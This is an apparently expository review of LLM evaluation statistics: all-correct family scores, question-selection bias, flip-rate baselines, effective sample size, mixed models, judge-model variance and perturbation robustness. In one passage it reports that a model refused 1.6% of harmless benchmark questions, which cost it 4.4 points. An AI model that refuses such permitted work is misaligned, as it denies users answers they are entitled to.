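*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies an all-correct score across both question versions and repeated attempts. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 questions intended to be easy for people. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original "seed" question and three variants. Of these families, 79 use images and 57 are text only.

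The group tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model attempted every question six times, without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge model, a language model that marks another system's answers. A different model reviewed the answers marked wrong and rated only 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible.

Each question in a family has its own pass@4 and pass^4, and the family scores combine them:

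family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − pass@4 of question 1) × … × (1 − pass@4 of question 4)

family pass^4 = (pass^4 of question 1) × … × (pass^4 of question 4)

The 4 in both names is the number of attempts at each question. With four questions in a family, family pass^4 requires all 16 answers to be right, and family pass@4 requires at least one. A single failure can lower family pass^4 sharply. If a model gets 23 of its 24 recorded attempts in a family right, its family pass^4 is 33%.

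The table compares eight of the 18 models. The last column is the single-attempt score raised to the sixteenth power, which is what family pass^4 would be if all attempts were independent and had the same chance of success.

| Model | Single attempt | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 | If all 16 were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% | 65% |
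| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models score between 96% and 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but their family pass^4 averages 85.8%. The order from second to fifth place is uncertain because the margins of error are 5 to 6 points. Across all 18 models, the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

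Family pass^4 covers 16 attempts, so if failures were independent, a model that passes 97% of individual attempts would score 0.97¹⁶, or 61.4%. The best models score 85.8% because their failures cluster on particular questions, and most families have none. Mistaking family pass^4 for four attempts would give an expected score of 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, and wrongly suggest that the failures were almost independent.

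Failures cluster mostly within single questions. If all 16 attempts were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would score 49%. Kelly and colleagues also calculate a baseline that keeps the model's record of repeated success on each question but treats the four questions in a family as independent. This gives 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%. So when the model fails a question, it tends to fail it again, but this is only a weak sign that it will fail related questions. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question.

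Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail for lack of ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. This argument is persuasive for occasional slips, but on average about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 failed attempts on that variant, compared with 11 on the other three combined. It may require something that current models can't do reliably.

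The variants also change more than the wording, and the correct answer can change. In one family, the seed question asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in an image. The variants use other images and ask about third letters, vowels or second consonants. Family pass^4 therefore measures dependability across closely related tasks, not only across different wordings.

### Where the failures were

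A language model that sorted the wrong answers by cause classified 73% as errors of visual perception, and a second model classified 72% that way. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Some errors were bound to be visual because 58% of the questions include an image. But the top nine models also had lower family pass^4 scores on families with images (64% to 89%) than on text-only families (83% to 97%).

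Longer reasoning improves vision scores only slightly. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision families.

Failures unrelated to ability also have a large effect on an all-correct score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. That is reasonable for judging a product, but the score without refusals (67.4%) is a better measure of perception or reasoning.

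There is no human score to compare with family pass^4, because people were tested only on the seed questions and answered each one once. Four people answered each seed without a calculator, and the benchmark includes only families whose seed at least three of them got right. On those seeds, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the top models were on single attempts at the whole benchmark.

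### Questions chosen because models failed them

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and then kept a variant only if at least one of seven models did so. When they later cut each family from four variants to three, they usually removed the one that models passed most often, unless reviewers had found a problem with another. Their scores therefore don't measure failure rates on everyday easy questions, which would probably be lower.

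This rule can also select questions that the models usually answer correctly. Five models attempt each question four times. If each attempt had a 97% chance of being correct, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one failure among the 20 attempts. For a variant, with 28 attempts, the chance would be 57%. Many questions could have entered the benchmark because of an isolated error, and the same models would probably do better on them if they tried again.

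Of the 18 models, 16 came out after the group had finished collecting questions, so the selection is less of a problem for comparing them. They may still share weaknesses with the older models used to choose the questions if both came from the same company. Selection doesn't seem to have made the variants harder than the seeds. For the top 12 models, pass^4 on variants and seeds differed by at most 4.5 points, probably because both sets of questions went through a similar filter.

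Selecting questions by how a system did on the original versions would distort the gap between its scores on the originals and the variants. If testers keep only the originals the system got right, some of those answers will have been lucky, so it will do worse on the variants even if the wording has no effect. Keeping only the ones it got wrong will make the variants look easier. Testers can avoid this by choosing questions without looking at the system's results, or by running the originals again after the selection and using only the new results.

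### One number or several?

Robustness alone is a poor basis for ranking models. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that Flan-T5-XXL was right 13% of the time on a set of factual questions, and that its results changed by an average of 0.06 in either direction when the wording changed. Mixtral-Instruct was right 39% of the time, and its results changed by 0.16. Flan-T5-XXL was more stable partly because it had few right answers that rewording could turn wrong.

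*State of What Art?* (2024) proposes a Combined Performance Score for models tested with several wordings of the same instruction:

CPS = best × (1 − (best − average))

Here "best" is the highest score for any one wording, and "average" is the mean over all wordings. The paper recommends this metric for choosing a model for a platform with many tasks, such as a general chatbot. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, has adopted it.

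However, this formula can reward sensitivity to wording. A model that scores 60% with every wording has a CPS of 0.60. A model that also averages 60% but reaches 80% with its best wording has a CPS of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Ranking the second model higher makes sense if the developer can find the best wording and always use it, but nobody can guarantee that on a general chatbot. The formula also doesn't separately account for the score with the worst wording.

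Rankings can be fairly stable however testers combine the measures. *FinTrace* (2026) averages nine measures of how well 13 models use software tools in long financial tasks. Leaving out any one measure barely changed the order (a rank agreement of at least 0.974, where 1 is identical). But *FinTrace* also calculates that if a model's pass rate fell from 0.530 to zero, meaning it completed no tasks, its overall score would drop only from about 0.79 to 0.729.

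*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, whatever positive weights a tester uses to average several measures, one system can have a higher combined score than another and still be worse on a critical measure such as robustness.

Choosing the weights also involves judging which failures matter most. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a paper on the accuracy requirement in the European Union's AI Act, acknowledges that a single value makes it easier to set a pass mark, but warns that combining measures builds in such judgements, sometimes unstated. A sensible compromise, which the paper on financial documents supports, is to set a separate minimum for each critical measure and use a combined score only to rank the systems that meet all the minimums.

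## Telling real sensitivity from chance

If a system scores 80% on the original items and 77% on their variants, the perturbation may have caused the three-point gap, or the gap may be chance. Several other things can move a score:

- which items the benchmark's makers happened to include
- which variants the tester happened to write
- the partly random choice of words in each answer
- the judge model, if there is one, which may mark the same answer differently the next time
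- silent updates, in which a provider changes the system without telling its users

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation from the choice of questions "data noise" and the variation in a model's answers to the same question "prediction noise". Sampling more answers to each question reduces prediction noise, but only adding more questions reduces data noise.

Silent updates are common enough to matter. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which companies offer their models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint a tiny prompt and recorded the probabilities of the possible first words of the reply. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, but any of these could shift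 a test's results. Running the originals and variants in mixed order in one session is a simple precaution, so that an update affects both.

### How often do results change anyway?

A tester can't attribute a changed result to new wording without knowing how often results change when the wording stays the same. To measure this, the tester has to run the unchanged prompt at least twice and use the flip rate between runs as the baseline.

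Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, but setting it to zero doesn't remove the need to tell real sensitivity from chance. Providers process many users' requests together, and Chauvin and colleagues explain that the other requests in a batch can slightly alter a model's calculations. Successive requests may also go to different processors.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times at temperature zero on 150 tasks that require calling software tools. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed result at least once in the ten runs. They also tried four harmless changes to the prompt, such as adding a general instruction to use the tools provided. Each model's accuracy stayed within about two points across these versions, but some individual results changed. The spreads they published imply the following average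 flip rates for a single pair of runs:

| Model | Same prompt twice | Two different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3% | 3.5% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the wording flipped no more results than repeating the same prompt did, so its 1.0% flip rate is no evidence of sensitivity to wording. The other two models' flip rates were more than two percentage points above their baselines from repeated prompts. The baselines are rough because each depends on only a few unstable tasks (one, three and four).

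Lowering the temperature just to make a test less noisy can also distort the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of getting each item right are spread evenly between 33% and 100%. Its average score is 67%, but at temperature zero it always gives the likelier answer, so it gets every item above 50% right and scores 75%. Testers should use the temperature the system will run at in use and reduce noise by making more attempts at each item.

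### A paired comparison

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items with one variant each, and a system gets 400 of the originals right. On the variants, 40 items go from right to wrong and 25 go from wrong to right, which leaves 385 right. Accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, from 80% to 77%, but the result changed on 65 items, or 13%.

Both scores come from the same items, so the tester should analyse the difference on each item, which is −1, 0 or 1. The standard error, which measures how much chance typically moves the average, is

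SE = √(40 + 25 − 15²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −6.1 to +0.1 points. A result like this more likely than not reflects a real drop, but the interval still includes zero. If the tester had treated the two scores as separate samples, the standard error would have been 2.6 points. Pairing is more precise because an item that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other, and taking the difference removes that shared difficulty.

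The test was also too small. Detecting a true three-point drop with 80% probability would take roughly 1,100 items like these, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

Now suppose that rerunning the originals flips 9% of the results. Random flips don't tend to lower the average, and the standard error of 1.6 points already includes them, so the estimated net change is still −3 points. But they could account for most of the 13% flip rate. Subtracting the 9% baseline leaves 4 points, equivalent to 20 items. If the two flip rates are treated as independent, this difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is only just distinguishable from zero.

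It is safer to rerun the variants as well. Take an item that the system gets right half the time in its original wording and every time in the new one. Two runs of the original differ half the time, and so do a run of the original and a run of the variant. The subtraction gives zero even though the wording had a large effect. If p is the chance of success on the original and q is the chance on the variant, subtracting the average of the two rerun rates solves the problem:

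[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If the variants also flip 9% of the time, the remaining 4% estimates the average of (p − q)² over all the items. This could mean that 20 items switched between certain success and certain failure while the other 480 were unaffected, or that every item's chance of success moved by 20 percentage points. The tester needs more attempts at each item to find out which.

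### Why 1,000 variants can be worth 294 items

A benchmark with 200 items and five variants of each produces 1,000 results, but they are not 1,000 independent observations. A system that fails one version of a question is likely to fail the others. The within-family correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if results in the same family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if they are always identical. For N items with m variants each, the effective sample size is

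N × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, this is 1,000/3.4, or about 294. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 2.3 points, not the 1.3 points you would get by counting every variant separately. Similar gaps occur on real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for the grouping and 0.44 points when ignoring it.

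Adding variants soon stops helping because the effective size can't exceed N/ρ, which is 333 here. A thousand unrelated items with one variant each would have an effective size of 1,000. If a new item takes the same effort as a new variant, adding items is always better for estimating an average score.

In practice, a new item usually costs more, because someone has to find it and confirm its answer. If each item costs c and each variant costs v, the variance of the average is proportional to (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)/N, and the total cost is N(c + mv). Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

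best m = √((c/v) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, two variants per item are best if an item costs six times as much as a variant, and five are best only if an item costs about 38 times as much. Each extra variant adds more information when the correlation is lower. With ρ = 0.1, the same 1,000 results would carry as much information as 714 independent ones. Testers also need several variants of each item for other purposes, such as comparing paraphrases with typing errors or calculating an all-correct score.

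To estimate the uncertainty correctly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole families, each made up of a question and all its paraphrases. In the example above, this would mean drawing 200 families at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score, thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated scores is the standard error. The paper also runs its analysis on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check for false alarms.

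### The mixed model in NIST AI 800-3

The effective-size formula summarises how alike the results in a family are, but it doesn't estimate how hard each question is. NIST's report AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, does this with a generalized linear mixed model. A simple model of this type is

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = θ + bᵢ, where bᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

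Here pᵢ is the system's chance of answering question i correctly. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 for a chance of 50% and about 1.4 for 80%. The system's ability is θ, and bᵢ is how much easier question i is than a typical one, with negative values for harder questions. A system with θ = 1.4 would have a 97% chance on a question with b = 2 and a 35% chance on a question with b = −2. The model is called "mixed" because it combines a fixed ability, θ, with random difficulties, bᵢ. Averaging the chances over the distribution of difficulties gives generalized accuracy, the score expected on similar questions.

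The model splits the variation in results into variation between questions, σ², and inconsistency between attempts at the same question, which has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, on the log-odds scale. The share of variation between questions is therefore σ²/(σ² + π²/3). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this formula to reviews grouped by scientific paper. This share isn't interchangeable with the ρ above, which describes the right-or-wrong results themselves.

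NIST compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, results were more consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more between questions, so adding questions would do more to steady the score. "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, showed the opposite pattern, so extra attempts at each question would help more.

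Keller and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones, using results from their 22 models on BIG-Bench Hard, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who expects to ask different questions has little reason to prefer the higher-scoring model in such a pair.

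The extra precision depends on further assumptions. The simple model above treats the questions as a random sample from a wider pool, although benchmark makers rarely draw them that way. It also assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale and that attempts at the same question are independent once its difficulty is known. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of a mixed model's assumptions against the data, and that doing so may also expose faults in the benchmark.

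Adding a term for the perturbation turns the model into a robustness test:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β × variant + bᵢ

The "variant" term is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and β is the effect of the change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used this model to reanalyse GSM-Symbolic, a test built from 100 grade-school mathematics problems with 50 variants of each. The original study had reported consistent drops across 25 models. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 open models and found a significant change in only 8, even before correcting for testing so many models. The other 12 were not necessarily robust, because with only 100 originals, the standard error of a baseline score of 80% is 4 points, and a moderate drop could easily go undetected.

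### Where to spend the next test run

Some perturbations, such as a new wording of the instructions, apply to every item at once. More items can't average out the effect of an unlucky wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates each source of variation from a small pilot study and then predicts the precision of larger designs. With the judge and temperature terms left out, the formula for N items, V wordings and R runs of each combination is

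variance of the average = σ²(items)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(item–wording combinations)/(NV) + σ²(other combination effects)/(NV) + σ²(reruns)/(NVR)

An extra item requires V × R runs, and an extra wording requires N × R runs. If the number of runs is the only limit, the tester should add items when σ²(items)/N is larger than σ²(wordings)/V, and wordings when it is smaller.

On MMLU, the multi-subject exam, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording terms for only 2.7%. Messing's method therefore used every item in the pool before adding wordings. When more runs were available, this had roughly half the error of a design that used only one wording. A design that used two-thirds of its runs for repeats did even worse, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's. Reruns are essential for measuring the baseline flip rate but are an inefficient way to reduce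 the error in an average.

The result depends heavily on having valid variants. Messing excluded a fifth wording that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because it led to many cut-off responses. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the wording share from 2.7% to 70%. (Romanou and colleagues also divide variance in this way in *Brittlebench*.)

### Has the distribution of answers changed?

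Many uses of language models, such as giving medical advice, have no stored answer to mark against. A tester who changes a detail in the prompt and gets different advice can't tell from one pair of answers whether the detail mattered. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, propose a test for this situation:

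1. Draw k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed prompt.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original answers, and of every pair made up of one original and one changed answer.
3. Measure how much these two sets of similarities differ. The result, ω, is the effect size.
4. Pool all 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and recalculate ω. Repeat this B times.

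If the prompt change had no effect, the real grouping should look like any random one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random splits with ω at least as large as the observed value) / (1 + B)

Rauba and colleagues tested nine models by putting each of eight roles, such as "doctor" and "comedian", before a healthcare question. GPT-4's answers changed significantly for two of the four non-medical roles but for none of the four medical ones. Gemma-2-9B's answers changed significantly for three of the medical roles and none of the others.

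Of the 72 tests, 18 were significant at the usual 5% level. If no role had any effect, about four would be expected by chance. Even with only 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For all 72, the threshold would be about 0.0007. At most two of the 18 results could pass, because only two had p-values below 0.001. The tester would also need at least 1,439 random splits to reach that threshold, since p can't be smaller than 1/(1 + B), where B is the number of splits.

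Bonferroni is strict and misses many real effects. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/72, the next with 0.05/71, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, which suits a wide search for weaknesses when the tester will recheck the findings. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to every comparison between models, including any the user might prefer to omit.

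A significant result means that the answers changed, but they may not have become worse. With enough samples, even a trivial change will be significant, so the tester has to consider ω as well as p. Rauba and colleagues found that both numbers depend on the embedding model.

### The best prompt keeps changing

Developers often try several prompts on a small set of questions and keep the one that scores best. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how repeatable that choice is. They ran 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random selections of questions from each of two benchmarks. Within each selection, they tested every prompt on the same questions, and the models always chose their most likely next word, so the main source of variation was which questions were selected.

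Even with 200 questions, three to five different prompts came first across the five selections for every model and benchmark. On GSM8K, the rankings from different selections agreed closely for the model Phi-3-mini (an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 is identical), yet three different prompts came first. The weak prompts were easy to identify, but the best ones were too close to separate. Choosing the wrong one of these makes little difference to performance, but the winner's narrow lead is not evidence that its wording is better.

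Du and colleagues suggest penalising prompts whose scores vary between selections. The evidence for this is weak. In 18 comparisons on questions not used to choose the prompt, the penalty gave a higher average than picking the prompt with the best mean six times, a lower average four times and the same average eight times.

### When the judge is sensitive too

A judge model adds its own variation to test results, which a tester can mistake for a weakness in the tested system. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts had a flip rate of 13.9% across repeated trials at temperature 1 and 7.9% even at temperature 0. Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance on a safety benchmark to the choice of judge and less than 0.5% to the wording of the judge's prompt.

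Wording matters much more in other settings. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five versions of their instructions. Human checkers had rated the versions as asking for much the same task. When the instructions stayed the same, repeated runs gave identical scores 89.8% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89. Agreement across the different wordings was far lower on most tasks.

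They then used one judge model to rank four systems under each wording. When the model judged whether answers to SQuAD v2, a reading test, were correct, the average rank agreement between wordings was only 0.18, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. About 41% of system pairs swapped order between two wordings, compared with 50% for random rankings. No ranks changed in MT-Bench-style ratings of everyday dialogues, but 10% of rank positions changed for a set of persona-based dialogues.

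A ranking of systems can stay the same even when individual verdicts change. Across the study, judges using the MT-Bench instructions had an average agreement of 0.28 when the wording changed, lower than the 0.47 for judges of correctness. Whether the ranking holds probably depends on how far apart the systems are. A clearly better system can stay ahead even when many individual scores change, but two nearly equal systems can swap places after a few changes. With only four systems, a single swap of neighbours lowers the rank agreement from 1 to 0.67, so the 0.18 is a rough figure.

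*JudgeSense* (2026) compares how well each judge agrees with itself across wordings and on exact repeats, for 25 judges and 880 items. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task that used an ordered scale and by no more than 0.057 on the others. Judges therefore need an exact-repeat baseline, as do the systems they mark.

Subasic and colleagues found that averaging over several wordings of the judge's prompt raised its correlation with human ratings on three datasets to about 0.54, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the default prompt. Keeping only the verdicts that a majority of wordings supported gave correlations of up to 0.63, but this drops the cases on which the judge was least consistent, so part of the improvement may come from the remaining items being easier.

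## Changes of wording, spelling and format

Many robustness tests keep the correct answer the same and change only surface features of the question, such as spelling, spacing or wording. Typing errors lower scores fairly consistently, most paraphrases do little harm, and the effect of layout varies greatly between models. Researchers disagree about how much of the change in scores comes from the models and how much from how testers mark the answers.

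Early work concentrated on format. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which varies only arbitrary choices such as separators, capitals and spacing, and reports the resulting spread in scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes this work and a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. Models have changed since then, and researchers now test spelling and phrasing as well as format. Some also compare the results with those from repeating the same prompt exactly, or question how the answers were marked. Definitions still differ between studies. "Typing errors", for example, may mean changing one word in ten or half of them.

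### Typing errors, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues applied 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The word-level changes include typos, stray spaces, split words and deleted common words such as "of". Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or new lines at each end of the text. They used GPT-4o to write three kinds of paraphrase. A fourth group of changes adds text such as a persona.

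The table gives the original scores of six of the models, averaged over the benchmarks, and the points each model lost under the most damaging change in each group.

| Model | Original score | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
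| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | none (score rose) |

Putting quotation marks around the text caused the largest drop, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points, or about half. Losses from word-level changes were more even across models, at 6 to 10 points each. However, each word had a 50% chance of a typing error, a far higher rate than most people's. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2% on MMLU and by an average of 4.3 points across the six benchmarks.

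Oddly, GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under every perturbation except padding, even extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.2 points. Such a uniform loss could come from some other difference between the original and altered runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they can't rule this out with their data.

They also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from the version of the question and how much from its difficulty. The version accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because a single run can't separate random changes from effects of the prompt. The shares don't measure lost accuracy. The erratic system described earlier, with a 90% chance of success on every attempt, would have a share close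 to 100% and no drop in accuracy.

Changes do more damage when they occur together. On MMLU, some pairs of perturbations lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%. The drop was larger on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs no longer ran. This is a weak test of understanding because HumanEval prompts contain the start of the program the model must continue, and splitting words there damages the code itself.

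### Changing the words or the sentence

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models. In one, a language model replaced words with synonyms. In the other, software identified which grammatical changes a sentence allowed, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, and the language model made one of them while keeping the vocabulary. The benchmarks were MMLU; 1,000 questions from SQuAD, in which models find answers in Wikipedia passages; and AMEGA, which scores free-form answers about clinical cases against medical guidelines.

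Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 for restructuring sentences. The difference was smaller on SQuAD (3.4 against 2.7) and on AMEGA (1.25 against 0.54, out of 50). Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of grammar.

The MMLU result needs caution because some variants are questionable. In one of the study's examples, a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the original wording is the theory's name, so a psychology student might also hesitate. The language model was instructed to preserve technical terms, but the study describes no human check that it did. On SQuAD, where the model was instructed to preserve the answer itself, the loss was less than half as large.

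This may also explain why changes of vocabulary lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and the open models by less than one point each in the tests by Romanou and colleagues. Romanou and colleagues paraphrased the questions, while Kostić and colleagues also rewrote the answer options, where technical names often appear. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which asked four models whom or what they would help first in an emergency, also found little effect from carefully screened paraphrases, with no reliable shift in the models' choices across 262 pairs of original and reworded prompts.

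### The same change on different tasks

A perturbation that sharply lowers scores on one task can have little effect on another. Otmakhova and colleagues found the clearest example with negation. When models had to decide whether the last line of a dialogue contradicted the earlier ones, adding a negation lowered the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 by 19, 24 and 30 points, on a measure that gives slightly more weight to drops from high scores. When they had to find the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence, negation lowered Claude's and Llama's scores by less than half a point. GPT-4o's fell by about 5 points, but that drop wasn't statistically significant.

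The answer keys account for the negation, so the dialogue result shows that models missed a change of meaning rather than overreacted to a change of form. Changing capital letters had the opposite pattern: it made no real difference to the dialogue task but lowered Llama 3.1's score at finding names by about 6 points, because English uses capitals to mark names.

The amount of repeated information in a text also seems to matter. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small models that make quick decisions. When 20% of the characters had errors, a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 28% of its answers on HANS, a set of short logical inferences, but no more than 3% on descriptions of patients who needed triage. According to the paper, this is because the patient descriptions contain several clues to the same decision, so some survive the errors.

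Business tasks often have no single correct answer. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on four such tasks at the software company ServiceNow: summarising support cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents and extracting details from requests. The inputs came from 420 synthetic IT problems. For most of the tasks, a judge model compared the replies to the original and altered prompts and rated their quality. The robustness score is

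1 − (share of pairs whose content differs × share of those pairs whose quality also differs)

The group also ran identical prompts twice, which gives the baseline that many studies lack.

| Change | Average score (0–100) | Points below baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt twice) | 94.3 | – |
| Spelling, spacing, tone or paraphrase | 85.5 | 8.8 |
| Requested output format | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| Order of the parts of the prompt | 76.3 | 18.0 |

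The score counts improvements as changes too, so these points are not losses of quality. Reordering the parts of the prompt, such as putting the instructions after the documents, had the largest effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5.2 scored 91.2 on these changes, only two points below its baseline. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 73.0 with a standard deviation of 21 points over five runs, so a single run would have been a very unreliable estimate of its average.

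Format problems also differed between models. Ministral 3 8B scored at least 88 when asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or HTML, but 58 for YAML. Gemma 3 12B never produced valid XML. Asking for a different output format arguably changes the task, but a company whose software reads XML still needs to know about this failure.

### Do rankings change?

Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Kostić and colleagues found that the order of 23 models on MMLU hardly changed, with a rank agreement of 0.98 after word substitutions and 0.99 after restructuring. These results are compatible because the first study counts how often the order changed at all, while the second measures how similar the orders were overall.

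In the 63% figure, a ranking counts as changed if even one pair of models swaps places, while the 0.98 measures how many pairs kept their order. In the published MMLU scores, word substitutions clearly reversed only two of the 253 pairs among 23 models. GPT-4.1 mini overtook GPT-OSS-20B, and Gemma 3 4B overtook Llama 3.2 3B. This ranking was very stable, but it would count as changed under the rule used for the 63% figure.

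Most of the reorderings among the six open models were probably small too. Splitting words in prompts that included solved examples gave an average rank correlation of 0.97, which is above the 0.94 that a single swap of neighbours gives among six models. When scores were averaged over all six benchmarks and prompts had no solved examples, 9 of the 15 perturbations left the order intact, and each of the other six swapped one pair of neighbours. Typing errors lowered every open model's score by at least 7 points but didn't change this overall order. Quotation marks did change it, because they lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points and the smaller Qwen3 4B's by only 7.2. Orders on individual benchmarks were less stable, and some of those changes may be due to chance, since there were no repeat runs.

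Changes in ranking depend as much on how close the models' scores are as on how far they fall. On MMLU, the 23 models' original scores ranged from 13% to 86%. Word substitutions lowered the scores of the 18 models above 60% by similar amounts, between 7.6 and 10.2 points, so few of them changed places. On SQuAD, seven models were within 0.7 points of each other on a measure of how similar their answers were to the correct ones, and GPT-4.1 Nano fell from eighth place to twelfth. On AMEGA, 12 models scored between 34 and 38 out of 50. Rank agreement on SQuAD and AMEGA was between 0.87 and 0.93.

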